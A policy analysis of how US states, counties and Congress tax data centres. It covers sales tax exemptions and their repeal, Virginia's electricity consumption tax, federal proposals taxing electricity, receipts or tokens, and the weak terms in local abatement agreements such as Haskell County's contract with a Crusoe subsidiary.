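A state can repeal the exemption for one kind of purchase and keep the rest. North Carolina now charges 7% sales tax on data centres' electricity, for billing periods that begin on or after 6 August 2026, according to EY's *North Carolina repeals sales and use tax exemption for electricity* (2026). Existing data centres pay it as well as new ones. A gigawatt campus would owe roughly $40–90 million a year, based on Epoch AI's and Foxconn's estimates of power costs. North Carolina still exempts servers, which are the most expensive part of the exemption. A data centre could avoid some of the tax by generating its own electricity, but it would need to buy the generators and fuel.

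In Washington, Governor Bob Ferguson wants to repeal the exemption for new data centres' servers and installation, which Senate Bill 6231 left in place. He expects this to raise more than $25 million a year, according to Robinson, in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*. The plan will be part of his 2027–29 budget proposal and needs the legislature's approval. Republican senator Drew MacEwen says it signals to businesses that they are not welcome, while a coalition that wants to halt construction says it "falls far short". The expected revenue is small because Washington expects few new data centres. But a single gigawatt campus could cost the state about 80 times as much in forgone revenue, so repeal would also protect it from a surge like Ohio's.

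Texas has much more money at stake. Senator Joan Huffman, who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, filed a bill in November 2026 to repeal the exemption, calling the revenue loss "unsustainable", according to KRIS 6 News' *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions* (2026). Governor Greg Abbott has also proposed ending it, according to Every Texan's *Testimony to Senate Finance Committee on Data Centers*. The legislature meets in January 2027. Warner and Thornton told their clients the exemption was "at real risk".

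That warning gives companies a reason to qualify quickly. If Texas kept approving about ten data centres a month from November until the following September, it would add about 100 to the 138 that had qualified by July 2026. If the final law lets existing holders keep their exemptions, which last 10 to 20 years, much of the projected $3.3 billion cost for 2028–29 would remain.

| Measure | Who would pay more tax | Status in December 2026 |
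|---|---|---|
| Washington, Senate Bill 6231 | Data centres that replace servers | In force since 1 July |
| Washington, governor's plan | New data centres | Proposed; needs the legislature's approval |
| Ohio, governor's pause | New applicants | In force until he leaves office |
| Ohio, Senate Bill 374 | New applicants from October 2027 | Had its first hearing in November |
| Arizona, budget freeze | New data centres | In force through 2029 |
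| Illinois, governor's pause | Companies without an agreement | Began on 1 July |
| North Carolina, electricity repeal | All qualifying data centres | In force since August |
| Texas, Senator Huffman's bill | New projects, and existing ones if the final law covers them | Filed; legislature meets in January |

### Companies that already hold exemptions

A state may save little if it leaves existing agreements in place, as Ohio has done. Donaldson describes contracts that exempt any data centre Amazon, Meta or Google builds in the state, until at least 2055 for Amazon, 2056 for Meta and 2058 for Google. Ohio's pause therefore does not affect even these companies' new projects, and it leaves in place exemptions that cost about $2 billion in state and local tax in 2025.

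Suppose a state's existing data centres would owe $500 million a year without their exemptions, and each year's new projects would add another $100 million a year, but 30% of the new projects go elsewhere once the exemption ends. If the state ends the exemption only for new projects, it collects $70 million in the first year and $350 million in the fifth. If the state also ends the exemption for existing data centres, and they all stay, it collects $570 million in the first year and $850 million in the fifth.

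Protecting existing holders also distorts competition. A company new to Ohio would owe more than $1.8 billion in tax on the computers for a gigawatt campus, while Amazon could build the same campus and owe none. The newcomer might then rent computing from Amazon or try to join another company's exemption agreement.

States still have good reasons to honour the agreements. Companies relied on them when they chose sites and spent billions of dollars, and Walczak argues that a state that breaks them will deter investors in other industries too. In Washington, opponents of Senate Bill 6231 told legislators that an exemption certificate was a contract and that ending it early would violate rights companies had already acquired. The legislature passed the bill regardless. In Ohio, Senator Kent Smith, who co-sponsored Senate Bill 374, wants to go further and recover past tax savings, but the bill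 would not do this.

A state can also reduce or end an exemption under the terms of its existing agreements. Ohio's tax authority may shorten or reduce an exemption if a company breaches its agreement. If the data centre closes or no longer qualifies, the authority may end the agreement and demand some or all of the exempted tax. These powers will rarely produce much money, because the requirements are easy to meet. A company can shut its data centre for up to 18 months without a breach, provided it claims no exemption during that time.

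A state can best preserve future legislatures' freedom to change an exemption at the time it grants one. It could promise to exempt the first set of servers and state that later purchases will be subject to the tax law in force when they are made. Companies would know what they were getting, and the state would not have to choose between breaking a promise and waiting until the 2050s for the exemption to end.

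### Should servers be exempt on principle?

The strongest objection to all these measures, which Walczak makes in detail, is that sales tax should not fall on business inputs, the things companies buy to produce something else. A sales tax is meant to tax what households consume. If a state charges 6% on $100 of servers and the operator passes the cost on, a shop that uses its cloud service pays $6 more. If the shop then raises its prices to cover this, its customers pay the $6 plus another 36 cents of sales tax on it. This "pyramiding" hides the true tax rate and falls hardest on goods with many stages of production. It also disadvantages local producers, since a competitor in another state may pay no such tax.

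Manufacturers already get the treatment Walczak recommends. Of the 45 states with a sales tax, 41 exempt manufacturing machinery automatically, and only New York and West Virginia do the same for all data centres. Texas's exemption for manufacturers' purchases is worth $11.5 billion a year in tax and causes little controversy. Walczak says the difference arose because states wrote their machinery exemptions for factories and later offered data centres similar treatment as an incentive, with conditions attached. By his reasoning, Ohio's exemption did not cost the state anything when purchases grew, because the state should never have taxed them.

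Critics reply that other businesses pay sales tax on many of their inputs, so an exemption for data centres is still a favour. Walczak concedes that every state taxes some inputs. Washington's sales tax covers sales to the "final consumer or end user", which ordinarily includes a business buying equipment for its own use. The exemptions are also selective. Ohio generally requires an investment of $100 million over three years, so a company with a smaller data centre can pay full tax on the same servers that Amazon buys tax-free. Texas excludes data centres that rent space to several tenants.

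Walczak would fix this by exempting all data centres automatically. That would be more consistent, but it would cost more than the present exemptions and give the state nothing in return. A state could also treat everyone alike by taxing all production equipment at a low rate. California does this for manufacturing machinery, which it taxes at a reduced state rate of about 3.3%, but it charges data centres the full 7.25%.

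Another, weaker reply is that much of what data centres produce escapes sales tax, so taxing the servers may be the only way to tax it. Walczak puts free consumer services at only about 15% of the output, and much of the rest is used to produce goods that the state taxes later. A tax on servers is therefore a crude way to tax the part that escapes.

He also cites a Tax Foundation model in which a data centre costing $1 billion earns $33 million a year before sales tax. It would pay $58.3 million in sales tax in its first year and $9.7 million, or 29% of its profit, in each later year. But $33 million is a return of only 3.3%, which few companies would accept. If it earned $100 million a year, the later payments would take about 10% of its profit. Sales tax on servers would still be a significant cost, and it would fall on weak projects as well as those that earn economic rent.

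The objection is right about how a good sales tax should work, and it is a reason to prefer other ways of taxing data centres' profits. But it does not show that a state must keep an exemption that only some companies can get. The state also still loses revenue if a data centre would have come and paid the tax without the exemption.

### Effects on investment

No one has yet measured whether the 2026 changes reduced investment, so there are only predictions. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, called Washington's law a "self-inflicted hit to the state's economy", according to GeekWire (2026). In Ohio, business groups and labour unions warned that the pause could send projects to other states, Fortune reported.

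The closest evidence comes from California, which has never exempted data centres' equipment. Among the seven leading states, it has 11.7% of existing data centres but only 3.7% of planned ones, according to a Pew Research analysis cited by Walczak. This is consistent with the tax discouraging new data centres, but Walczak acknowledges that California has other high costs. New Jersey also taxes the equipment and is still among the 20 states with the most data centres, helped by its closeness to Wall Street.

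Even with more time, the effect will be hard to isolate. Projects that open in 2027 may have secured their exemptions years earlier. Several states changed their rules within a few months of one another, so companies had fewer untaxed places to go. In November 2026, Ohio voters also approved all 21 local measures to restrict or block data centres, so a fall in construction there could have more to do with those votes than with tax.

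Better records would help researchers compare projects that lost the exemption with similar ones that kept it. North Carolina now requires quarterly reports of the tax paid on data centres' electricity. These reports, the first of which is due in October 2026, will show whether the centres' consumption keeps growing. At a hearing in Texas, a resident proposed that companies disclose their utility bills and file annual reports as a condition of the exemption, according to Government Technology. States could also collect data on planned server purchases and the other sites a company considered.

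## Taxing data centres directly

A state that has promised companies a sales tax exemption can still raise money from them by taxing something else. Virginia did this in June 2026, when it kept its exemption and began to tax the electricity that data centres use. In August, Democrats in Congress proposed federal taxes on data centres' electricity and revenue, and on the text that AI models process.

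### Choosing what to tax

The base of a tax is the quantity it applies to, such as kilowatt-hours or sales. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that a government should choose the base to fit the tax's purpose. To discourage a harm, it should tax the activity that causes the harm, or the closest thing it can measure. To share in the gains from AI, it can tax profits or revenue, even if the tax doesn't change what companies do.

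| Tax base | How to measure it | What it encourages | How to avoid it | Can it single out AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | Utility meters | Efficient chips and cooling | Generate power on site, if the tax covers only purchased power | No |
| Capacity reserved | Contracts with the utility | Realistic requests and steady use | Build a private power supply | No |
| Revenue | Company accounts | Owning data centres instead of renting them | Sell cheaply to a related company | Only if companies report AI sales separately |
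| Tokens processed | AI providers' usage records | Shorter prompts and answers | Run a model in-house | Yes, but it mostly misses training |

A tax on electricity is the simplest to administer because utilities already meter it. It also covers all of a data centre's activity, whether a company is training a model, serving customers or doing its own work. But a tax of about a cent per kilowatt-hour gives operators little reason to save power. At Virginia's rate of 1.1 cents, a gigawatt campus running constantly would owe $96 million a year, about 1% of the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates such a campus costs to own and run.

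An electricity tax also doesn't separate AI from other computing, since one building may run both a chatbot and a search engine. Faivre and Cen ask whether the power used for search results should count as AI-related, because those results indirectly produce data for training models. Senator Mark Warner's bill to withdraw full expensing from AI data centres covers facilities whose use is at least 20% AI, but Lautz and colleagues note that it doesn't explain how to calculate that percentage. Their ten-year revenue estimates range from $17.5 billion to about $47 billion, depending on the share of data centres they assumed would meet the threshold (35% to 70%) and on their assumptions about green building certificates, which would let a data centre keep the deduction.

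Alternatively, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing all the data-centre activity of any company that markets itself as selling AI. Officials would not have to inspect servers, but a company might cut its tax bill by changing its advertising.

Taxing reserved capacity makes more sense than taxing electricity use if the aim is to protect other electricity customers. Utilities plan for the demand they expect from data centres, and if a data centre then uses less, other customers may have to cover some of the cost. Suppose two data centres each reserve 100 megawatts, but one uses all of it and the other only half. Under a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the first would owe $9.6 million a year and the second $4.8 million. Under an annual tax of $96 per reserved kilowatt, both would owe $9.6 million, which would give the second a reason to reserve less.

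From January 2027, Virginia will charge large customers for reserved capacity through electricity rates rather than a tax. They must pay for at least 85% of the distribution and transmission demand they contract for and 60% of the generation demand, according to the American Action Forum's *Virginia's New Data Center Electricity Rate Class*. These payments help fund the grid, so a capacity tax would partly charge for the same thing again. The tax would be easy to administer, though, because the Virginia General Assembly has told the state's utility regulator to collect figures on data centres' contracted demand every year.

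Revenue is a closer measure of the gains from AI than electricity use is, but it is hard to measure when a company runs its own service, such as a chatbot, in its own data centre, because the company doesn't sell the computing separately. A tax on sales of computing would fall on a start-up that rents servers but not on a larger rival that owns them. Faivre and Cen warn that this could encourage large companies to build their own data centres.

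A token is a small piece of data, often part of a word, that an AI model reads or produces. AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, and a tax on tokens would not apply to ordinary computing. But it would also not apply to most model development, and if it covered only purchases from outside providers, companies could avoid it by running models themselves.

A flat rate per token would also raise the price of the cheapest models by the largest percentage. A tax of 10 cents per million tokens would add 20% to the price of a model that costs 50 cents per million, but only 1% to one that costs $10. Taxing a percentage of the price would avoid this. It would also avoid arguments over how to count tokens, since different models can split the same document into different numbers of them.

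### Virginia's budget dispute

The dispute in Virginia was mainly between Democrats. Since 2008, the state has exempted data centres' computer equipment from sales tax if they invest $150 million and create 50 jobs, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. The exemption was due to last until 2035, but in 2026 the Senate's finance committee approved a budget that would have ended it on 1 January 2027. Senate leaders said they were "firm as concrete" on the date. The industry warned that ending the exemption early could halt investment in the state.

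Governor Abigail Spanberger and the House of Delegates opposed repealing the exemption without first studying the effect on business, Virginia Business reported. The regular session ended without a budget, and the two sides were still arguing in June, with the fiscal year ending on the 30th. The impasse threatened to cause Virginia's first government shutdown, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*.

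On 16 June Senator Louise Lucas, who chairs the finance committee, offered to keep the exemption if data centres paid a fee on their backup generators. She said the fee would not break the state's existing commitments to data centres, RealRadio804 reported. It would have been $35 to $45 per kilowatt of generator output, depending on capacity and emission standards, and would have raised $582 million in fiscal 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). Much like a capacity tax, the fee would have charged a data centre the same amount however often its generators ran. Unlike an electricity tax, it would also have given operators a reason to install cleaner generators.

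Three days later, House and Senate leaders agreed to tax electricity instead. The legislature passed the budget on 22 June, and Spanberger said it would "ensure this industry pays its fair share", according to Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). She signed it on 30 June.

The deal left out proposals to limit data centres' air pollution and to make developers build their own carbon-free power, according to Canary Media's *Virginia slaps data centers with big new tax*. Two Republican senators and eight Republican delegates voted for it. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* describes the compromise as essentially what industry lobbyists asked for. Campaigners for tighter limits on data centres were disappointed, and the Piedmont Environmental Council's *Virginians' Electric Bills Are on the Line* calls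 the tax and the budget's environmental studies "token gestures".

### How Virginia's tax works

Data centres pay $0.011 for each kilowatt-hour they use from 1 July 2026 until 1 July 2028. A data centre with a constant load of 100 megawatts uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year (100,000 kilowatts for 8,760 hours), so it owes about $9.6 million. At an average load of 70 megawatts, it would owe about $6.7 million.

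The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) defines a data centre as a facility whose main service is to centralise the storage, management and processing of digital data. The definition requires equipment that can handle at least one megawatt of power and cooling, and excludes facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* infers from this exclusion that AI is the main target, but the definition also covers data centres that store photographs or run a bank's software.

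Operators pay the same rate on electricity they generate themselves. This removes the most obvious way to avoid the tax, which matters because some large data centres build their own gas plants. Operators must report their use every quarter to the state's environmental agency and pay the tax each month to the State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities.

The law makes no exception for wind or solar power, so it gives operators no reason to choose cleaner electricity. This may matter less because Virginia was due to rejoin a regional carbon market in July, and Faivre and Cen warn against taxing environmental harm that another charge already covers.

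The state can keep no more than $600 million a year from the tax. The Commission must refund the rest, less its own costs, to operators in proportion to what they paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, revenue reaches the cap when data centres use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, equivalent to a constant load of 6.2 gigawatts. If they used 80 billion, the Commission would collect $880 million and refund about $280 million, which would reduce the effective rate to 0.75 cents.

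Because of the cap, growth beyond 6.2 gigawatts would bring the state no extra money from this tax. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, suggests that the revenue could give Virginia a financial interest in seeing more data centres built. The cap partly addresses this concern, because any such interest would end once revenue reached the cap, unless legislators later raised it.

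The Virginia General Assembly expected the tax to raise the full $600 million in each of its two years, but at the pace of early receipts it would raise only about $156 million a year. The Commission told a Senate committee in October that it had collected about $26 million for July and August, when it should have collected about $100 million, according to *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* (Scott, 2026).

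The shortfall probably stems more from delays in collecting the tax than from low electricity use. Receipts of $26 million imply that the state's data centres used an average of only 1.6 gigawatts. That is implausibly low, since JLARC reported in 2024 that Northern Virginia alone had a quarter of all data-centre capacity in the Americas. Some operators may have received their bills late or not yet paid. Officials said they were still "optimistic" about reaching $600 million (Kutner, 2026, *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million*).

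### Who bears the tax, and who might leave

The company that pays the utility bill owes the tax. In a building with many tenants, that may be the landlord, which can pass the cost on to its tenants. Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026) advises owners and customers to check how their contracts allocate the tax.

Customers bear less of the tax when they can easily go elsewhere. An operator in Virginia that raises its prices may lose business to data centres in states without the tax, so it may have to absorb much of the tax. A federal tax would also apply to all its American competitors, so it could raise prices with less risk of losing customers. If operators passed on all of Virginia's tax, the cost of computing at a gigawatt campus would rise by about 1%.

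Faivre and Cen argue that passing the tax on to customers can be useful if the aim is to reduce a harm, because higher prices reduce demand. Passing it on is a bigger problem for a government that wants the largest technology companies to pay.

Companies could also avoid the tax by building in another state, though Virginia's current rate is probably too low to persuade many of them to do so. Moving to North Carolina would save little, because its new sales tax on data centres' electricity is roughly 0.5 to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, compared with Virginia's 1.1 cents. A company that left Northern Virginia would also lose the region's fibre network and closeness to major customers.

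Model training is easier to move than services that must respond quickly to users, so it would probably leave first if the tax rose. But for developers choosing a site in Virginia, repeal of the sales tax exemption and local opposition are bigger risks than a higher tax. TaxProf Blog reports that a company owned by the investment firm Blackstone recently abandoned its part of a proposed 2,100-acre campus near the Manassas battlefield because of local resistance and a procedural fault in the rezoning.

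Another objection is that taxes should be neutral between industries. Lautz and colleagues raise this objection against the federal proposals, but it also applies to Virginia's tax. A factory that uses 100 megawatts owes nothing under that tax, even though it may strain the grid as much as a data centre that owes $9.6 million.

The objection is strong if Virginia wants to make companies pay for that strain, because then it should charge every large user. It is weaker if the state only wants revenue from an industry that already receives special treatment. The refunds and the two-year limit suggest revenue was the aim, as Greenberg Traurig points out. But if the state wanted to tax industries neutrally, it could narrow the data centre exemption instead of adding a new tax.

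### Proposals in Congress

The federal proposals would apply in every state, so companies could not avoid them by moving from Virginia to Texas. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass tax bills through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. That makes a tax easier to enact than many other kinds of AI regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren has also called for an AI tax that accounts for data centres' energy use, but Representative Andrea Salinas, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Greg Casar have made more detailed proposals.

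Salinas's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026), is the simplest. It would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by any data centre with a power capacity or peak load above one megawatt. A data centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts would owe $8.76 million a year. In Virginia, it would owe about $18.4 million a year in federal and state taxes combined while the state's tax lasts.

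The bill would divide the revenue equally among five funds. Four already exist and pay for land conservation, affordable housing, hazardous waste clean-up, and highways. The fifth, a new fund, would cover the cost of federal loan guarantees for energy projects.

Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That implies national consumption of 176 billion kilowatt-hours, or a constant load of about 20 gigawatts. Revenue would grow quickly if construction continued. The five one-gigawatt campuses due to open in 2026 would add about $440 million a year if they ran at full load.

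The bill imposes the tax on "each data center" without specifying whether the owner, the operator or a tenant must pay it. It taxes all electricity a data centre uses, which seems to include power generated on site, but does not specify who would measure that power. Nor does it specify whether several buildings on one campus count as one facility, so a company might try to divide a site into units below the one-megawatt threshold. Unlike Virginia's law, the bill has no exclusion for internet and telephone facilities, which also contain equipment for transmitting data.

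Wyden's plan, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, goes further. It would first remove three federal tax benefits from new data centres. They could no longer use full expensing or receive money from Opportunity Zone funds, which get tax breaks for investing in poorer areas. Rent from new data centres would also lose the favourable tax treatment given to real estate investment trusts, companies that own property and generally avoid corporate tax by paying out most of their income.

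The plan would then tax data-centre operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate". Small local operators would be exempt unless they sold services to one of the largest cloud companies. Small corporate IT departments would also be exempt if they served only their own company's staff and the company did not sell AI or cloud services. All but the largest companies would get a discount equal to the share of a data centre's assets that predate 2024, so a company with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20% less. The discount would shrink as operators replaced their old servers.

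To deal with companies that sell computing to themselves, the staff propose to set a minimum for taxable receipts. Officials would add part of the cost of a data centre's assets to its yearly expenses, then add a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The company would pay tax on this minimum or its actual receipts, whichever was higher. Suppose a gigawatt campus costs $8.5 billion a year, the profit margin is 10% and the tax rate is 2%. The minimum would be $9.35 billion, and the company would owe at least $187 million, even if it reported only $5 billion of sales to a related company.

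The minimum would make avoidance harder, but for companies whose receipts fall below it, the tax would effectively apply to costs. A company with a half-empty data centre could owe tax on revenue it had not earned. The staff may offer a limited credit to companies whose receipts later rise above the minimum.

Companies could still arrange their business to stay below the thresholds. The minimum might apply to any operator with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, an amount that a single one-gigawatt campus could exceed at Foxconn's prices. It might also apply where a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services uses more than half of a site. Such a customer could avoid this second test by using just under half of each of several sites, although the staff also want the rules to cover financing deals that give a large company effective control.

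The staff say the tax would fall primarily on the companies behind the construction boom, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google could pass some of it on to the thousands of businesses that rent computing from them. Lautz and colleagues also point out that the plan would exempt "internet infrastructure" and "small local" operators without defining either term. The tax rate and the use of the revenue are undecided, although Wyden wants to give priority to people harmed by the economic changes that AI brings.

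The most important gap is data centres abroad, where Lautz and colleagues fear investment would go. The staff acknowledge the problem but say it needs more thought, partly because other barriers may keep data centres in the United States. They already have a rule that data centres in space would owe the tax on services to American customers, and Congress could extend it to data centres in other countries. Faivre and Cen note that companies cannot move consumption as easily as servers. However, officials applying the extended rule would have to work out how much computing foreign companies sold to Americans.

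Casar's bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, would tax tokens at a rate linked to the unemployment rate, Leddy reports. The money would go into a trust fund to pay for a new agency in the Department of Labor and job programmes in areas such as childcare, health care and housing construction. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, said it would tax "certain uses of AI, especially when they lead to job cuts".

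The national unemployment rate can't show which uses of AI replace workers. If the tax rate rose with unemployment, an ordinary recession would increase the tax, and a company that used AI to help its existing staff would pay the same per token as one that had replaced them. Counting tokens wouldn't distinguish the two companies either. Officials would therefore need a separate test for job losses, and Faivre and Cen expect measures of AI that replaces workers to be difficult to define.

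Some economists would tax the owners of capital more heavily instead of taxing data centres or tokens. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings argue that a specific tax on AI would slow its adoption without necessarily raising enough to address the national debt, according to Leddy. They favour broader changes to the taxation of capital, whose owners are likely to receive much of the gain from AI. These changes would not require governments to define a data centre or count tokens. But Virginia would still need electricity rates or a local tax to charge data centres for the strain they put on its grid.

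## Bargaining over a single site

Counties and cities usually bargain with one developer at a time, and some have little to bargain with except a tax break. In June 2026, the developer CyrusOne withdrew its request for a property tax abatement on the second phase of a project in Freestone County, Texas. County Judge Lloyd Lane, the elected head of the county's government, said, "We no longer have any say in anything they do out there," according to the Freestone County Times' *CyrusOne rescinds tax abatement request, commissioners hear concerns*. Floyd County, also in Texas, is considering an abatement for a proposed Amazon campus partly so it can require air cooling, which would use less groundwater, according to RFD-TV's *Texas County Uses Tax Incentives to Steer Data Center Development*.

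### From the request to the contract

A deal usually begins when a developer asks for a tax abatement. Officials can compare the request with their own rules and earlier deals. Haskell County, Texas, for example, posts both on its website.

Developers often ask officials to sign a confidentiality agreement before sharing their plans. The AI Now Institute's *Economic Development* says these agreements are widespread and sometimes keep even other local officials from learning about a project. A county can reasonably protect trade secrets, such as the design of a company's servers. But residents can't judge a deal without knowing the parent company, the size of the tax break, and how much water and power the site will use. The agreement should let the county publish these details well before the vote.

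The next step is a fiscal estimate, which compares the tax a project would pay with the cost of the roads, policing and other services it would require. The AI Now Institute wants an independent study published at least 90 days before officials approve any incentive. Each local government also needs its own figures. The Perryman Group's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025) estimated that a campus in Abilene, Texas, would eventually raise yearly property tax by $166.7 million for the school district, $21.6 million for the city and $20.2 million for the county, which would get less than 10% of the total. These figures include tax on growth elsewhere in the local economy, which is much less certain than tax on the campus itself.

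The two sides then negotiate the tax abatement. In April 2026, Guadalupe County, Texas, approved one worth an estimated $500 million for a $14.5 billion campus, according to The Real Deal's *CloudBurst secures tax breaks for Central Texas data center* (2026). The AI Now Institute would prefer no abatements but suggests a limit of 50% for about three years if a county must grant one. It also wants to protect school taxes, noting that one Oregon school district lost $18 million in 2024 because of abatements for Amazon's data centres.

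A payment in lieu of taxes returns part of what the county gives up. Some developers also sign a community benefits agreement, a contract that promises residents benefits such as local hiring or money for neighbourhood projects, usually in exchange for their support. The AI Now Institute considers these agreements a weaker way to protect workers than a local law or a condition of the building permit, because each agreement covers only one project. If a community uses one, the institute wants it to be public and legally binding, with substantial penalties, and suggests making it a condition of the permit.

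After signing, the county has to check that the company keeps its promises and use the clawback if it doesn't.

### A signed agreement in Texas

Haskell County has an agreement with Haskell DC Owner, LLC, a company set up by the data-centre developer Crusoe. Crusoe's chief legal officer signed the agreement on 21 July 2026. The site covers about 2,000 acres.

The county gives up all its property tax on the buildings and equipment for ten years, except the part that repays county debt. The project can have up to seven phases, and each gets its own ten-year period if the company certifies that phase as complete by the end of 2039. The company must invest at least $1 billion in the first phase, but the later phases have no minimum.

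In return, the company pays $10 million a year or 25% of the county tax that would have been due on the buildings, whichever is greater. The 25% calculation excludes servers, the most expensive part of a campus. The company also pays $10 million in instalments by June 2027, $600,000 a year for each phase with an abatement, and up to $1.5 million for sheriff's deputies, patrol cars and radio equipment. If it built only the first phase, it would pay about $117.5 million by the end of the ten years.

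The company must create 50 full-time jobs, however many phases it builds. If it falls short, its yearly payment is apparently meant to rise by the percentage of jobs missing, so with only 30 jobs a $10 million payment would become $14 million. The printed formula has a bracket in the wrong place, however, and taken literally it would add $494 million to that payment. A court would probably correct such an obvious mistake, but officials should test every formula with real numbers before signing.

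Replacement servers can qualify for another ten years without county tax, again except for the debt portion. During those years, the company owes no yearly payment and has no job requirement. If it finished a phase in 2039, the county's commitments could last into the early 2060s.

### Weak terms and how to spot them

**Payments that don't grow with the site.** The table shows what the company would pay Haskell County each year as the site grew, leaving out the smaller payments. It assumes the county's tax rate, excluding debt, is 50 cents per $100, buildings are 30% of the site's value, and nothing has depreciated.

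| Value of site | County tax without the abatement | Yearly payment | Payment as a share of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million | 200% |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $10 million | 20% |
| $40 billion | $200 million | $15 million | 7.5% |

On these assumptions, the deal is generous to the county if the site stays small and very cheap for the company if it grows. Inflation also erodes a fixed payment. At 3% a year, the tenth $10 million payment would be worth about $7.7 million in first-year dollars.

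The table assumes one yearly payment for the whole site, but the agreement is unclear about this. The payment clause refers to "any Phase receiving an Abatement", which suggests a single payment. Another clause applies most terms to each phase as if that phase had its own contract, and does not list the yearly payment among the exceptions. On that reading, seven phases would together owe at least $70 million a year while all of them had their first abatements.

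An official can spot the general problem by checking whether a contract sets a fixed dollar payment but lets the company add phases or equipment. A better term would combine a minimum payment with a percentage of the tax on everything at the site, including servers.

Haskell County's agreement counts contractors' full-time jobs at the site and does not exclude construction, so the company could meet its job target partly with temporary work on later phases. Guadalupe County's abatement comes to just over $1 million for each of the 480 jobs expected, so it matters a great deal how many of them are permanent.

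A draft agreement should raise concern if its definition of a job includes the word "contractor" or sets no minimum duration. The AI Now Institute's *Conditions*, written for federal support, recommends reporting temporary and permanent jobs separately and checking companies' claims against unemployment-insurance wage records. A county could also count jobs only after construction has finished.

The company that signs an incentive agreement may have few assets, because developers commonly set up a separate company for each site, which makes borrowing easier and limits their losses. El Paso's abatement agreement, for instance, is with Wurldwide LLC. In *What El Paso gave up for one data center*, the campaign group Celaya Solutions calls Wurldwide a Delaware shell company and says the city gave it two 80% tax breaks in return for 50 jobs.

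The local company may be unable to pay when the county makes a claim. Haskell DC Owner stays responsible for payments if it transfers part of the agreement, but the contract contains no guarantee from Crusoe. Haskell DC Owner can also transfer the agreement to anyone who will own the buildings or equipment, without the county's consent.

An official can spot this by comparing the name on the signature page with the company that made the proposal, then reading the assignment clause. The county can ask for a guarantee from the parent company or a bank. The AI Now Institute also proposes applying limits and penalties to the parent company and all its subsidiaries together, so that a company can't avoid them by moving a project into a new subsidiary.

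The clawbacks in Haskell County's agreement are hard to use. The county relies mainly on a yearly certificate in which the company declares that it has complied. Officials may inspect the site, but only with ten business days' notice and on a date both sides accept. If they find a breach, the company has at least 60 days to fix it, and sometimes 150. The company can also go to court, and the county can't end the agreement until the case is over.

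The minimum payment protects the county less than it seems to, because the county's only remedy is to cancel the abatement and recover the tax it gave up, minus what the company has already paid. Cancelling is a drastic response to a minor breach, and it would also end the county's yearly payments. On the table's assumptions, the county would recover only interest and legal costs from a $1 billion site, because the payments would already exceed the abated tax. The company could stop paying $10 million a year, let the county cancel, and owe $5 million a year in ordinary tax instead.

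Texas's audits of state sales tax exemptions showed that checking compliance can make a difference. An official reading a draft should ask who verifies compliance, what evidence they use, and whether there is a penalty the county would realistically impose. The AI Now Institute recommends automatic clawbacks in proportion to the breach. Under these, a company that delivered 80% of its promised jobs would lose part of its support, and officials would not have to decide whether to end the whole deal.

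### Taxing the equipment instead

Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's highest concentration of data centres, taxes their equipment at its general rate for business property. The rate will stay at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value through 2027, according to the Blue Ridge Leader. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that data centres were expected to pay the county $1.3 billion in 2026.

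Data centers now provide almost 40% of Loudoun County's tax revenue, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), by the local civic group Loudoun Coalition, puts their share of local taxes at 45%. The money has allowed the county to cut its tax rate on homes and other real estate from $1.285 per $100 in fiscal 2012 to $0.805 in fiscal 2026, according to Rizer's *Workloads Watts Where They Land* (2025). The lower rate saves the owner of a $700,000 home $3,360 a year.

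Most of this revenue comes from servers and other equipment, which the county depreciates quickly, according to Bisnow. The table uses illustrative percentages to show how this depreciation affects the tax on $1 billion of servers at Loudoun's rate.

| Year | Taxable share of purchase price | Tax if the operator keeps the servers | Tax if it replaces them in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $20.8 million | $20.8 million |
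| 2 | 40% | $16.6 million | $16.6 million |
| 3 | 30% | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 4 | 20% | $8.3 million | $8.3 million |
| 5 | 10% | $4.2 million | $4.2 million |
| 6 | 10% | $4.2 million | $20.8 million |

The tax falls by 80% in four years and recovers only when the operator buys new servers. If the operator waits a year longer than expected, the county receives $16.6 million less than it budgeted. A county with data centres of different ages has steadier revenue, but it still depends on companies continuing to buy servers.

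Loudoun County once overestimated its revenue because operators upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, mainly due to electricity grid problems, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. The county then forecast more cautiously and underestimated its revenue.

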